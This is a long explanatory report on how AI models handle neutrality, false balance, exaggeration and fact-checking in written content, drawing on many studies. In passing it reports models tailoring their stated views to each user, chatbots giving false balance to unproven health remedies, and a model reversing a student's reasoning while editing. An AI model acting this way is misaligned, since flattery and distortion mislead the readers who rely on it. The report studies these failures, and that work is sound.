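4. Nobody can confirm that neutrality has been achieved, since the consequences of an action are uncertain and its true intent is hidden.

They add technical reasons. People choose the training data and rate the answers, and their biases affect the model. A model also picks its words partly by chance, so even one that is neutral on average could slant a particular article.

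The point about silence is strongest where readers have few other sources. In Anthropic's October sample, users asked to be told whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. If a model provides no information about an obscure ballot measure, the side with more money for leaflets may benefit.

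Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree. For a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question by offering related information, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the bias. A whole system can treat every user alike, mirror each user's own views, or come with documentation of its biases. The last is a market of models with different biases for people to choose from.

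Refusing to answer is safe and clear but unhelpful, while presenting many viewpoints can overload readers and make weak positions look credible. An answer that avoids taking a position can still be slanted. For example, if someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies with the current share, that figure may sound like a recommendation.

The best reply to the argument is that few publishers need the kind of neutrality it rules out. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* allows that a narrower form may be achievable for people who accept the values behind it, such as tolerance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) makes a related point using John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought that neutrality of effect, in which no view gains or loses support, was impossible. A football referee is not neutral in this sense, since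 one team usually wins, but can still apply the same rules to both.

An editor can check the Mill Street article in the same way, by seeing whether it gives both figures and whether it contains a verdict, without knowing how it will affect the council's vote. But someone still has to decide whose positions count. Bus passengers may face a detour, and people on the next street may get the diverted traffic. The reply therefore works once people agree on which positions to include, but the impossibility argument still applies to choosing them.

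### Should settled questions be exempt from balance?

False balance means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence is unequal. Fisher and colleagues warn that a model can create false balance by treating opposing views equally, and that the quality of information may differ between political camps. An article that gave equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism would look fair but mislead its readers.

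As written, none of the rules requires a model to balance a well-supported fact with a false claim. Anthropic asks for several perspectives only where there is no consensus, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". The federal rules list truth-seeking alongside neutrality.

People disagree over who decides what is settled. An exemption lets the developer decide, and people who reject the consensus will see its use as the bias that the rule was meant to prevent. Fisher and colleagues write that their decision procedure handles some questions poorly, including "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people may classify it differently. They also note that Rawls left the word "reasonable" vague. The federal memorandum doesn't specify which principle prevails when a factual answer seems ideological to one party.

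Some proposed exemptions also cover moral questions. Fisher and colleagues tested models on opinion questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and judged direct answers best. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers. Whether Claude was too cautious or GPT-4o too opinionated depends on whether one accepts the researchers' judgment. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement.

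The exemption works better when applied to individual claims than to whole topics. Injuries on Mill Street fell from nine to four, and an article can state that as fact because it is a matter of record. The closure may have caused the fall, but numbers this small vary from one half-year to the next, so the article should hedge that claim. Whether fewer injuries are worth lower sales is a question of values, so the article should present both sides. The same division applies to climate change, where the human cause is a matter of fact but the right level of a carbon tax depends on values.

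Anthropic's main measure may discourage this approach. Its grader checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong, and the published description makes no exception for topics with lopsided evidence. Some of the prompts are requests for research that supports a position. If one side has ten good studies and the other has one, a model that reports this accurately could score lower on even-handedness than a model that pads out the weaker case.

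## Does avoiding opinions make an article more useful or less?

Calm wording can make an article more useful, but leaving out a conclusion that the evidence supports probably makes it less useful. On questions of value, such as whether to keep the death penalty, readers tend to prefer text that takes no side. The evidence comes from studies of headlines, essays and chatbot answers, and nobody seems to have tested whether blog readers understand more, or decide better, when the writer withholds a verdict.

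### Calmer headlines

The strongest support for calm wording comes from Rony's University of Maryland dissertation, *When News Headlines Go Wrong* (2025). Rony showed 399 people in the United States three headlines each, mostly about health, science and lifestyle. Some people saw misleading originals, while others saw versions that a researcher had manually corrected by removing emotional words, adding context or signalling uncertainty. In one headline, the researcher cut the opening, "Bloody secret revealed", but kept the fact that producers of lab-grown meat use the blood of unborn cows.

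| Correction | Credibility: original / corrected | Correct answers out of 3: original / corrected | Stated engagement: original / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional words removed | −1.17 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 1.82 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| Context added | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.88 / 1.97 | −0.10 / −0.11 |
| Uncertainty added | 0.13 / 0.43 | 0.78 / 2.03 | −0.14 / 0.15 |

Removing emotional words raised credibility by 1.45 points on an index with an average of about 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1. The other two corrections had no statistically clear effect on credibility. All three improved understanding by at least a point out of three, and none significantly reduced engagement.

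The gain in understanding comes partly from how Rony prepared the headlines. Rony first tested the pairs on 20 people, aiming for at least 70% to understand the corrected version and for the original to score at least 20 points lower. Three pairs fell short, so Rony reworded them. The dissertation's figures also conflict in places. For the uncertainty headlines, one regression implies a gap in understanding of almost three points, but the group averages differ by 1.25.

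The engagement result doesn't show how a calm headline would do in a feed full of emotional ones. Besides rating the headlines, participants picked which of four they would click on, but emotional headlines competed only with other emotional headlines.

The experiment gives publishers reason to cut words such as "shocking" and add qualifiers such as "pending confirmation". It doesn't give them reason to withhold opinions, which it did not test. Strong opinions don't require sensational language, since a reviewer can calmly call a product useless.

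### What else a model changes

The researcher who corrected Rony's headlines changed only a few words in each, but a model asked to neutralise a text may change much more. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested models on Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, under which editors should, among other things, prefer nonjudgmental language and avoid stating opinions as facts. The tests covered only wording, not whether an article gave each viewpoint its proper share of space.

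The models first had to tell biased passages from versions that Wikipedia editors had already neutralised. The best prompt was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many passages biased, while Mistral-Medium called too few. The models relied heavily on strong words as signs of bias. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite, and GPT-4 treated the insult as Wikipedia's own opinion. A blog that used such a model to remove bias could lose accurate reports of what people in a dispute had said.

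GPT-4 then rewrote 200 biased passages under four different prompts. On average, it removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It also added more words than it deleted:

| Average per passage, leaving out common function words | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 8.0 |

In one case, the editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", while GPT-4 rewrote much of the passage. Telling the model to make only necessary changes helped, but it still made many extra edits.

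When 147 ordinary readers compared the rewrites without knowing who had made them, they chose GPT-4's as the more neutral about 70% of the time. They also found GPT-4's more fluent, which may have influenced their judgement of neutrality. Wikipedia editors did not rate the rewrites. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the editors' own changes as the standard, so the 37% measures disagreement with editors, not the share of good edits.

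The editors did not always show better judgment than GPT-4. In a passage about a herbal medicine clinic, an editor changed "can treat" certain conditions to "treats", which sounds more certain. One of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat" instead.

These models date from early 2024 or before, so their detection scores are weak evidence about current ones. Newer tests measure excessive editing directly. *UnBias-Plus* (2026), a tool that marks biased phrases and suggests neutral ones, comes with scores for needless edits and invented content. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) scores rewrites on whether they fix a particular violation and preserve the facts. To stop models from returning the original text, its test fails any rewrite more than 98% similar to it. This rule could also fail a good edit, such as adding "may" to a long sentence.

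Newer models still make heavy edits. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for them because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. The models had also received an expert's comments on each draft, which may have encouraged larger changes. But students who revised their own essays after the same kind of feedback changed the meaning much less.

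The revised essays were more impersonal but no less emotional. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% but used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. A publisher who wants an unemotional article can't assume that a model's revision is unemotional just because it no longer contains "I".

### Essays without a position

Models can also make a text less opinionated without being asked. In another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, and 27 of those relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model.

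Participants chose how much to use the model, so this does not prove that it removed their opinions. Those without a strong view may have been happier to let it write. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone.

Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, compared 145 essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, such as boxing, fox hunting and the lottery. They counted smaller signs of a writer's opinion: hedges, "boosters" that express certainty, words that show the writer's attitude, and references to the writer.

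| Per 1,000 words | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| References to the writer | 0.08 | 3.20 |
| All | 12.26 | 37.55 |

This does not make the writing neutral. The prompt asked for a persuasive style, and a sentence such as "The lottery harms the poor" takes a side without any of these markers. Readers lose information about how sure the writer is, because GPT-4 made more flat assertions than the students did, so on this measure a text can sound detached and still be overconfident.

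Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, similarly describe ChatGPT's essays as coherent and well organised but more impersonal towards readers than the students' essays. Using fewer markers is not always a fault, however. The students used more than published researchers do, and Jiang and Hyland suggest that inexperience may have led the students to overuse them.

An article without a position can read as generic because a position helps a writer decide what to include. A reviewer who thinks a mattress is too soft for heavy people has a reason to explain its foam and leave out its colours. A writer with no view tends to list every feature and end with a sentence like "The right choice depends on your needs", which would fit any product.

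Jiang and Hyland did not ask anyone to read or rate the essays, so their study doesn't show that readers find articles that avoid opinions less useful. They cite interviews in which the way students expressed a stance influenced how economics tutors judged their essays, but tutors grading arguments want something different from people choosing a mattress.

### How people rate neutral answers and refusals

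On political questions, people seem to prefer neutrality. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes research in which more than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 questions. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and higher in quality, and were more likely to trust them. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the perceived left-leaning bias fell most among Republicans.

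The neutral answers still had content. One on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that US states remain divided. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, warns that an answer may seem neutral but be factually wrong, and that some questions of fact or principle should matter more than how slanted an answer appears.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of AI responses to factual questions, which included correct answers, false answers and refusals. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals without an explanation got an average satisfaction rating of about 1.2, while a system that never refused averaged 3.38, even though some of its answers were false.

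Briefly explaining a refusal, for example by saying that the model had found conflicting information, raised the rating to 1.91 when refusals were rare but made no clear difference when they were frequent. Refusing some questions did not make people think the system's other answers were more accurate, so a publisher can't count on readers to see restraint as a sign of care. But the refusals did not clearly lower people's overall rating of the system.

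An article that avoids opinions is more likely to resemble partial compliance than outright refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses "partial compliance" for responses that give general information related to a request without specific guidance. A mattress review does much the same when it explains what to look for but never recommends a mattress.

These ratings measure what people like, which is a poor guide to what helps them. Readers may like a false answer and then act on it, or like an even-handed article that obscures how strong the evidence is.

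### False balance: an invented sleeping tablet

Suppose that a company sells a herbal sleeping tablet for £25 a month. Six trials with 2,400 people in total found that it worked no better than a dummy pill. One trial with 30 people found that those who took it fell asleep 12 minutes sooner. No trial found serious side effects. A model told to avoid opinions might write:

> In one trial, people who took the tablet fell asleep 12 minutes sooner, and trials found no serious side effects. But other trials found no benefit, and the tablet costs £25 a month. Whether it is right for you depends on your needs.

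With a reasoned verdict, the article might read:

> The tablet probably doesn't work, so most people should save their money. In six trials with 2,400 people in total, it did no better than a dummy pill. One trial found that people who took it fell asleep 12 minutes sooner, but it had only 30 participants. Trials found no serious side effects.

Every factual statement in the list is accurate, so checking each one against the source would find no errors. But the list creates a false balance by giving one trial of 30 people the same weight as six trials with 80 times as many. The last line makes this worse by suggesting that the tablet's effect depends on what the reader needs.

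The second article would avoid false balance even without its first sentence, because readers would see how many trials and people support each side. A publisher who doesn't want to give advice can therefore report the evidence fairly. The verdict helps readers who don't know how to compare trials. It also adds a judgement about money, and someone who thinks £25 a month is a small price for a slim chance of better sleep could reasonably disagree.

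Real chatbots produce this kind of balance. In February 2025, researchers asked five of them 250 health questions for an audit published in the medical journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to the BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, half of the answers could plausibly have led people towards ineffective treatment or harm. The researchers looked particularly for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. Particle.news' *Audit Finds Health Chatbots Frequently Mislead on Medical Advice* reports that when the researchers asked for options better than chemotherapy, the chatbots often gave a brief warning and then listed herbal medicine, acupuncture and special diets.

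The 50% also includes inaccurate and incomplete answers, so it is not a rate of false balance. The chatbots declined to answer only twice. The researchers designed the questions to draw out misinformation, which probably made the results worse than they would be in ordinary use, and the chatbots have since changed. Still, the chemotherapy example shows that a disclaimer does little when it is followed by a list of unproven remedies presented as options.

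### The case for holding back

A human reviewer with poor judgement misleads their own readers, but a model with the same fault can repeat it on every site that uses the model. Readers who check a second or third site may then mistake the repetition for independent agreement. This is the best reason for a developer to be more cautious about verdicts than a columnist.

Opinionated chatbots can also change minds. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 people each discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so these percentages are imprecise. The balanced chatbot may still have influenced people, although some of the 31% would probably have changed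 their answers anyway.

Readers may also want to decide for themselves. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) reports on a chatbot that helps voters explore party positions. In interviews, users valued the overview and the chance to compare parties directly. For choices like this, a recommendation could replace a judgement that belongs to the voter. But people further to the right were more likely to see the chatbot as biased.

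This argument is weaker when the question is factual. A reader can't make a free choice about the sleeping tablet without knowing that six large trials found no benefit. Readers can still reject a verdict when the article explains the reasons for it, and those reasons help them decide more than an uninformative list would.

A model's verdict may not reflect any stable judgement, which is the third reason for restraint. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested whether models change their views to suit the user, with pineapple on pizza as a harmless comparison topic. On a scale where 5 is neutral and higher scores favour pineapple, Claude averaged 8.2 with users who liked it and 4.5 with users who disliked it. Grok, DeepSeek and Gemma scored between 0.9 and 3.2 with users who disliked it.

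Such flattery is harmless when the subject is pizza, and a model may be harder to sway on facts. But a shop that asks for an honest review of "our best-selling mattress" also reveals what it wants to hear, and the review could then present the shop's preference as the model's conclusion.

Models can also settle on an answer too soon. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* quotes another medical study, which concluded that doctors keep several possible diagnoses open while models "collapse prematurely into single answers". A confident diagnosis of a rash or chest pain could do more harm than a balanced list of possible causes that advises the reader to see a doctor.

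However, a model that misreads the trials of the sleeping tablet will still choose the wrong pros and cons even if it leaves out the verdict, and readers may find the error harder to notice without a stated conclusion. Leaving out the verdict works better when the article explains why, for instance because the trials conflict or the answer depends on what the reader values.

### Which articles need a verdict?

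The arguments on each side carry different weight depending on the kind of article:

| Kind of article | Stronger case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Election guide or moral dispute | No verdict | The answer depends on the reader's values |
| Health claim that good trials have tested | State the conclusion | An even list can hide strong evidence |
| Health claim with little or conflicting evidence | No verdict | Any firm answer would be a guess |
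| Advice on one person's symptoms | No verdict | The writer can't examine the reader |
| Product comparison with real test results | Recommend | Readers want help choosing |
| Product review without any testing | No verdict | The model has never used the product |
| Personal column | Take a position | Readers came for the columnist's view |

A product comparison should specify whom its recommendation suits, since the best mattress for a heavy sleeper may be a poor choice for a light one. If a model writes "I slept better from the first night" about an untested mattress, it has invented an experience as well as an opinion, and balance elsewhere in the review would not make up for that.

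Many articles need both approaches. The writer can state what the record shows and leave the question of values open, as with the closure of Mill Street.

In a personal column, the opinion has to come from the columnist. A model can improve the wording, but the columnist should check both the conclusion and the reasons for it. In the essay about self-driving cars, Claude Haiku kept the student's conclusion that America was not ready but replaced the student's reason with one against that conclusion.

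## How can exaggeration be reduced without losing the reader?

A publisher can try to reduce exaggeration at four points: in the prompt, while the model picks each word, after the draft is finished, and in the goal that training rewards. Researchers have tested remedies at all four, but few experiments measured both whether the text stayed accurate and whether readers still wanted it.

### Better instructions and better material

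The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt. The line should name what the model has to preserve, because a general request for accuracy can backfire. Belem and colleagues added their three instructions, including the one to preserve certainty, to a request for news rewrites. The share of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the source fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

Only the instruction about certainty balanced the errors, so that models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. A channel that uses it should exaggerate less overall, though many individual rewrites would still be too strong or too weak. Belem and colleagues also suggest showing the model examples of faithful rewrites, or having a checker reject drafts that change the source's certainty, but they did not test either idea.

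Changing the material a model is given may help more than changing its instructions. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that extracts claims from news articles, ties each one to its source passage, and writes the summary from those claims. It scored 0.91 on a measure of faithfulness, against 0.85 for a rival system, and its summaries matched the strongest conventional summariser on standard quality scores. Those scores are a weak measure of how well the sentences flow. A creator could copy the approach by giving the model a short list of checked facts instead of a whole paper, though nobody seems to have tested this for hooks or scripts.

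### Steering each word

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, published in March, step in while the model is writing. Their system starts from a neutral headline. Before the model adds each word, two smaller "guide" models score the candidates. One guide penalises clickbait and the other rewards chosen kinds of engaging language:

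score(y) = log p(y | x) + λ_pos S_pos(x + y) − λ_neg S_cb(x + y)

S_pos = Σ w_k S_k

Here *x* is the headline so far, *y* is a candidate for the next word, and p(y | x) is the probability that the main model assigns to *y*. S_cb is the clickbait guide's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely it is that the headline is turning into clickbait. Each S_k measures one engaging feature, such as curiosity or emotional framing, and w_k is 1 to encourage it, 0 to ignore it or −1 to discourage it. The weights λ_pos and λ_neg set how much each guide counts, and an editor can change them for each headline without retraining any model.

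Suppose the headline so far is "City rents" and the main model is choosing between two verbs. All the numbers below are invented, with λ_pos at 0.5:

| | "explode" | "rise" |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Engagement score | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Clickbait score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Relative weight without the clickbait guide (λ_neg = 0) | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Relative weight with it (λ_neg = 1) | 0.18 | 0.22 |

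The clickbait guide makes "rise" more likely, but because its score cannot exceed 1, a weight of 1 shifts the odds between two words by a factor of at most 2.7 at each step. If the main model rated "explode" ten times as likely as "rise", "explode" would still be more likely unless the editor raised the weight.

Aperstein and colleagues trained their guides on real Reuters headlines as neutral examples and a clickbait version of each written by GPT-4o-mini, which used up to three tactics, such as exaggeration or a provocative question. They also included partial headlines so that the guides could learn to score unfinished lines. The clickbait guide reached an AUROC above 0.99 on headlines it had not seen. AUROC is the chance that the guide scores a randomly chosen clickbait headline higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, and random guessing would give 0.5. The researchers expected a near-perfect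 score on such artificial data, and the guide may partly have learned to distinguish GPT-4o-mini's writing from Reuters's.

The results for the whole system consist of five example headlines. One neutral original, about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract, became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" with the clickbait guide switched on. The rewrite drops the figure and hints at a problem that isn't in the original. A headline about a gambling boom in Venezuela still ended up with a "Desperate Struggle" and a "Frenzied Quest for Luck".

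This may be because both guides were trained on the same clickbait versions, with no examples of headlines that were engaging but restrained. The engagement guide therefore rewards features that appeared in its training data only in exaggerated form, while the other guide penalises those same features.

Aperstein and colleagues conclude that the controlled headlines are more faithful and still engaging, but they did not measure factual accuracy, and they leave tests with human judges and real audiences to future work. Neither guide takes the article as input, so a false but calm headline such as "Evening screen use delays sleep" would probably go unpenalized.

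*PrefixNLI* (2025) uses word-by-word guidance to keep a summary consistent with its source. At each step, a model checks whether the unfinished summary follows from the source. The evaluation counts how many finished sentences the source supports, which is the measurement the headline system lacks. It also records fluency and the extra time the checks take.

### Checking the draft claim by claim

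Checking afterwards works on any draft, whoever or whatever wrote it:

1. Split the draft into information units.
2. Find the source passage that bears on each unit.
3. Label the unit as supported, wrong, incomplete or absent from the source.
4. Keep it, repair it from the passage, or delete it.
5. Go through the source's main limits and add any that the draft has lost.

Applied to the attention-seeking script about the invented sleep study, the first four steps give this:

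| Unit of the script | Passage | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your phone is wrecking your sleep! | Units 3 and 4 | Wrong | Change to "In one study, heavy screen users took longer to fall asleep." |
| Scientists tracked people for four weeks. | Unit 1 | Incomplete | Change "people" to "62 office workers at one company" |
| The 11-minute difference | Unit 3 | Supported | Keep |
| Three days of lost sleep a year | None | Absent | Delete |
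| Blue light and noon | None | Absent | Delete |
| Leave your phone in the kitchen | None | Absent | Delete |

The fifth step adds "It was an observational study, so screens may not be the cause." The repaired script is 59 words long, down from 65, because deleting three lines removed more words than the corrections added. It is also duller, and the new opening partly repeats the main finding.

Each step can go wrong. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article and Gemma-27b only 14, so the error rate per claim depends on which model extracts the claims. Repairs can also introduce new drift. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", and considers the case where the editor notices the mistake but adjusts the surrounding text to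 fit it. A final fact-check should therefore come after all edits are finished.

### How accurate are automatic checkers?

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a checker on 29,320 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a source text. The checker uses models from three companies. It splits each claim into parts, has at least two of the models check each part, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree.

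Its score of 79.5% was level with the best published system in November 2026. The score is the average of two rates, the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches:

| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore, average of 11 datasets | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| One of its readers alone | 89.1% | 66.6% |
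| GauntletScore, summaries of full news articles | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| The same reader alone, same summaries | 97.4% | 36.8% |

The lower half is closest to an automated blog, where a summary of several sentences may have one wrong detail. That dataset contained only 57 unsupported claims, so the rates for catching them are imprecise. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They have released its verdict on every claim, which lets others check the score but not the system itself.

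Even a checker this good raises many false alarms when most claims are right. If 95 out of 100 claims are supported, a checker with the average rates would catch about four of the five unsupported claims but also reject about 17 of the supported ones, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. Automatically deleting every rejected sentence would remove a lot of good material, so a person should check the source passage first.

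The checker can save some of that work. When two readers confidently agreed that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, but they reached that agreement on only a fifth of the claims.

### Why do checkers miss omissions?

A checker starts from a sentence in the draft, and a missing fact leaves it none to start from.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with medical notes written from transcripts of consultations. They made flawed copies of accurate notes by removing, adding or altering one fact, then had models score each copy and its original. Across eight task setups, the models scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in 50% to 63% when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%.

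Rewording the prompt, taking a vote among several answers and tuning the prompt automatically did not solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the better of two versions still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the complete ones.

A script leaves out most of its source, so the checker also has to decide which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) separates whether a fact belongs in a summary from whether it is there, and learns what belongs from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. Most channels lack a comparable archive, but they could use a fixed list instead, such as who took part, the type of study, the size of the effect and what remains uncertain.

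*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for omissions in summaries. It changes one fact in the source, for example turning "three quarters" of schools into "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall more if the summary includes the fact. This method separated complete summaries from incomplete ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best method that only compared the texts. Its AUROC fell to about 0.6 after an adjustment for the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning. The method also requires someone to choose which fact to test.

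### How many scripts would be free of errors?

If a script makes eight claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the script has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of containing no errors. If checking removes four in five errors and adds none, each claim has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance of an error-free script rises to about 92% (0.99⁸).

In general:

share of clean scripts = [1 − e(1 − c)]ⁿ

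Here *e* is the chance that a claim is wrong, *c* is the share of errors that checking removes, and *n* is the number of claims. If *c* is 77.2%, GauntletScore's average, about 91% of scripts would have no wrong claims. If *c* is 57.9%, its result for summaries of full news articles, about 84% would.

The 95% figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one for plain summaries. In Serra-Garcia's study, about 96% of the units in GPT-3.5's informative summaries were accurate, compared with 78% in the freelancers' informative summaries. At 78%, only about one in seven scripts with eight claims would be fully accurate.

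Real errors tend to come in groups. If a model mistakes the sleep study for an experiment, it may get the hook, the explanation and the advice all wrong. Suppose that 10% of scripts rest on such a misreading and 32% of their claims are wrong, while only 2% of claims are wrong in the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%, but 77% of scripts have no errors, instead of the 66% expected if errors were independent. The misread scripts average about 2.6 errors each.

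Grouped errors also make checking less reliable if the checker misreads the source in the same way. Suppose the checker fixes every error in the ordinary scripts and none in the misread ones. It would remove only 36% of the errors, leaving more than three times as many as in the independent case, even though about 90% of scripts would come out clean, close to the 92% above. It therefore makes sense to check with another company's model and to have a person confirm the type of study first, since one correction there can fix several claims.

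None of these figures count omissions.

### Changing what the model is rewarded for

It is hard to remove exaggeration by checking every draft if training keeps rewarding it. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, used data from 32,487 tests in which the website Upworthy showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Fine-tuning a model to prefer the most-clicked headlines made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common.

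Sudhir then had a language model propose reasons why one headline had beaten another, tested those reasons against more of the data, and used them to guide the fine-tuning. The resulting headlines performed better, used a richer vocabulary and were rated well by human evaluators. The method also reached much higher engagement with only a quarter of the tests.

One of Sudhir's examples suggests why the reasons headlines win may be a better guide than the winning headlines themselves. Two headlines for an article on the death penalty got 26 clicks from 2,974 views and 19 from 3,017. The first had a 38% higher click rate, but a gap of seven clicks could easily be chance. A model trained to copy the winner would still learn from that gap, whereas a reason has to hold up across many tests. However, Sudhir's slides report no check of the headlines against the articles, so the method may reduce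 clickbait phrases without reducing factual errors.

A reward can also combine several goals. *Beyond Quality* (2025) trains a model to write advertising headlines with a reward that includes predicted clicks, variety and quality as judged by people. For news or science, the reward could also penalize unsupported claims, which the training by El and Zou did not do. This suggestion has not been tested on scripts, and a model trained against an imperfect checker could learn to make the kinds of error that the checker misses.

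### What does caution cost in appeal?

Writers often leave out caveats because they expect to lose readers. Of 428 press releases on biomedical and health research that major UK universities and journals issued in 2011, only 14% contained a suitable caveat about cause and effect. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether caveats put readers off in four experiments. In three of them, people read short news stories with and without caveats. The caveats made the researchers seem more cautious, but people found the stories just as interesting and easy to follow. In the fourth, journalism students picked press releases for a mock newsroom and were no less likely to choose those with caveats.

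*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with real journalists. The researchers randomly assigned 312 press releases to receive suggestions for more accurate causal claims, a statement of what the type of study could show, both, or neither. News outlets covered 55% of the releases whether or not the researchers had suggested changes to the claims. Outlets covered 53% of the releases for which the researchers had suggested a statement about the study, and 56% of the rest. Press offices rejected some of the suggestions, and many releases were already cautious, so the trial could have missed a small loss of coverage.

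Expressing uncertainty may reduce sharing more than interest. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2.16 million tweets about research. Among tweets by the same user, one that was one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer retweets. In an experiment with 292 people, participants were slightly less willing to share uncertain messages and trusted them less.

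However, the experiment compared two extremes. One confident version said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" the benefit of a probiotic, while the uncertain one said it "might potentially" help. A single "may" falls between them. One clear sentence about the main limitation is probably better than a hedge in every line, though neither study compared the two approaches.

The wording of that sentence matters too. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* advises against relying on stock phrases such as "a single study showed", which can still sound too certain. SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes an experiment in which news became more credible when the study's own scientists disclosed its limits, but not when outside scientists did.

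### Writing rules and their cost

These rules follow from the evidence above and from the experiments on summaries. The word counts are for the script about the sleep study:

| Rule | Words | Likely effect on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Say who took part | 5 more | Not tested separately |
| Give the type of study and what it leaves open | 12 more | No clear loss of interest or news coverage |
| Begin that sentence with "The researchers say", if they did | 3 more | More credible |
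| Use a verb that the evidence supports | 0 to 2 more | Perhaps slightly fewer shares |
| Report results in the past tense, about the people studied | None | Not tested; may feel less personal |
| Delete any claim without a source passage | 28 fewer | Not tested; may lose a vivid line or useful advice |
| Choose short, common words and cut emotional ones | Usually fewer | More engaging and more credible |

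The first three rules add 20 words, about the length of one of the eight scenes in a PaperTok script. If a script can't fit them all, who took part and what the study leaves open should take priority over an extra statistic or a metaphor. The caveat should probably also come right after the finding, because some viewers will leave before the end, although the experiments did not test this placement in videos.

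The rule to report results in the past tense comes from research by Peters and colleagues, in which laypeople took generic claims to apply more widely than most scientists did. Readers are less likely to forget whom a result is about if they read "The office workers took longer to fall asleep" instead of "Screen users take longer to fall asleep".

Simple wording is the easiest way to recover some appeal. Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024) reports that headlines with common, shorter words drew more engagement in laboratory experiments and real-world trials. Rony's finding that unemotional headlines were more credible also supports plain wording. A question can also make a good hook, as long as it doesn't assume an answer the study didn't find.

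The closing advice is the hardest thing to replace, since viewers like to leave with something to do. For the sleep study, an honest ending would be that nobody knows yet whether leaving the phone in the kitchen would help.
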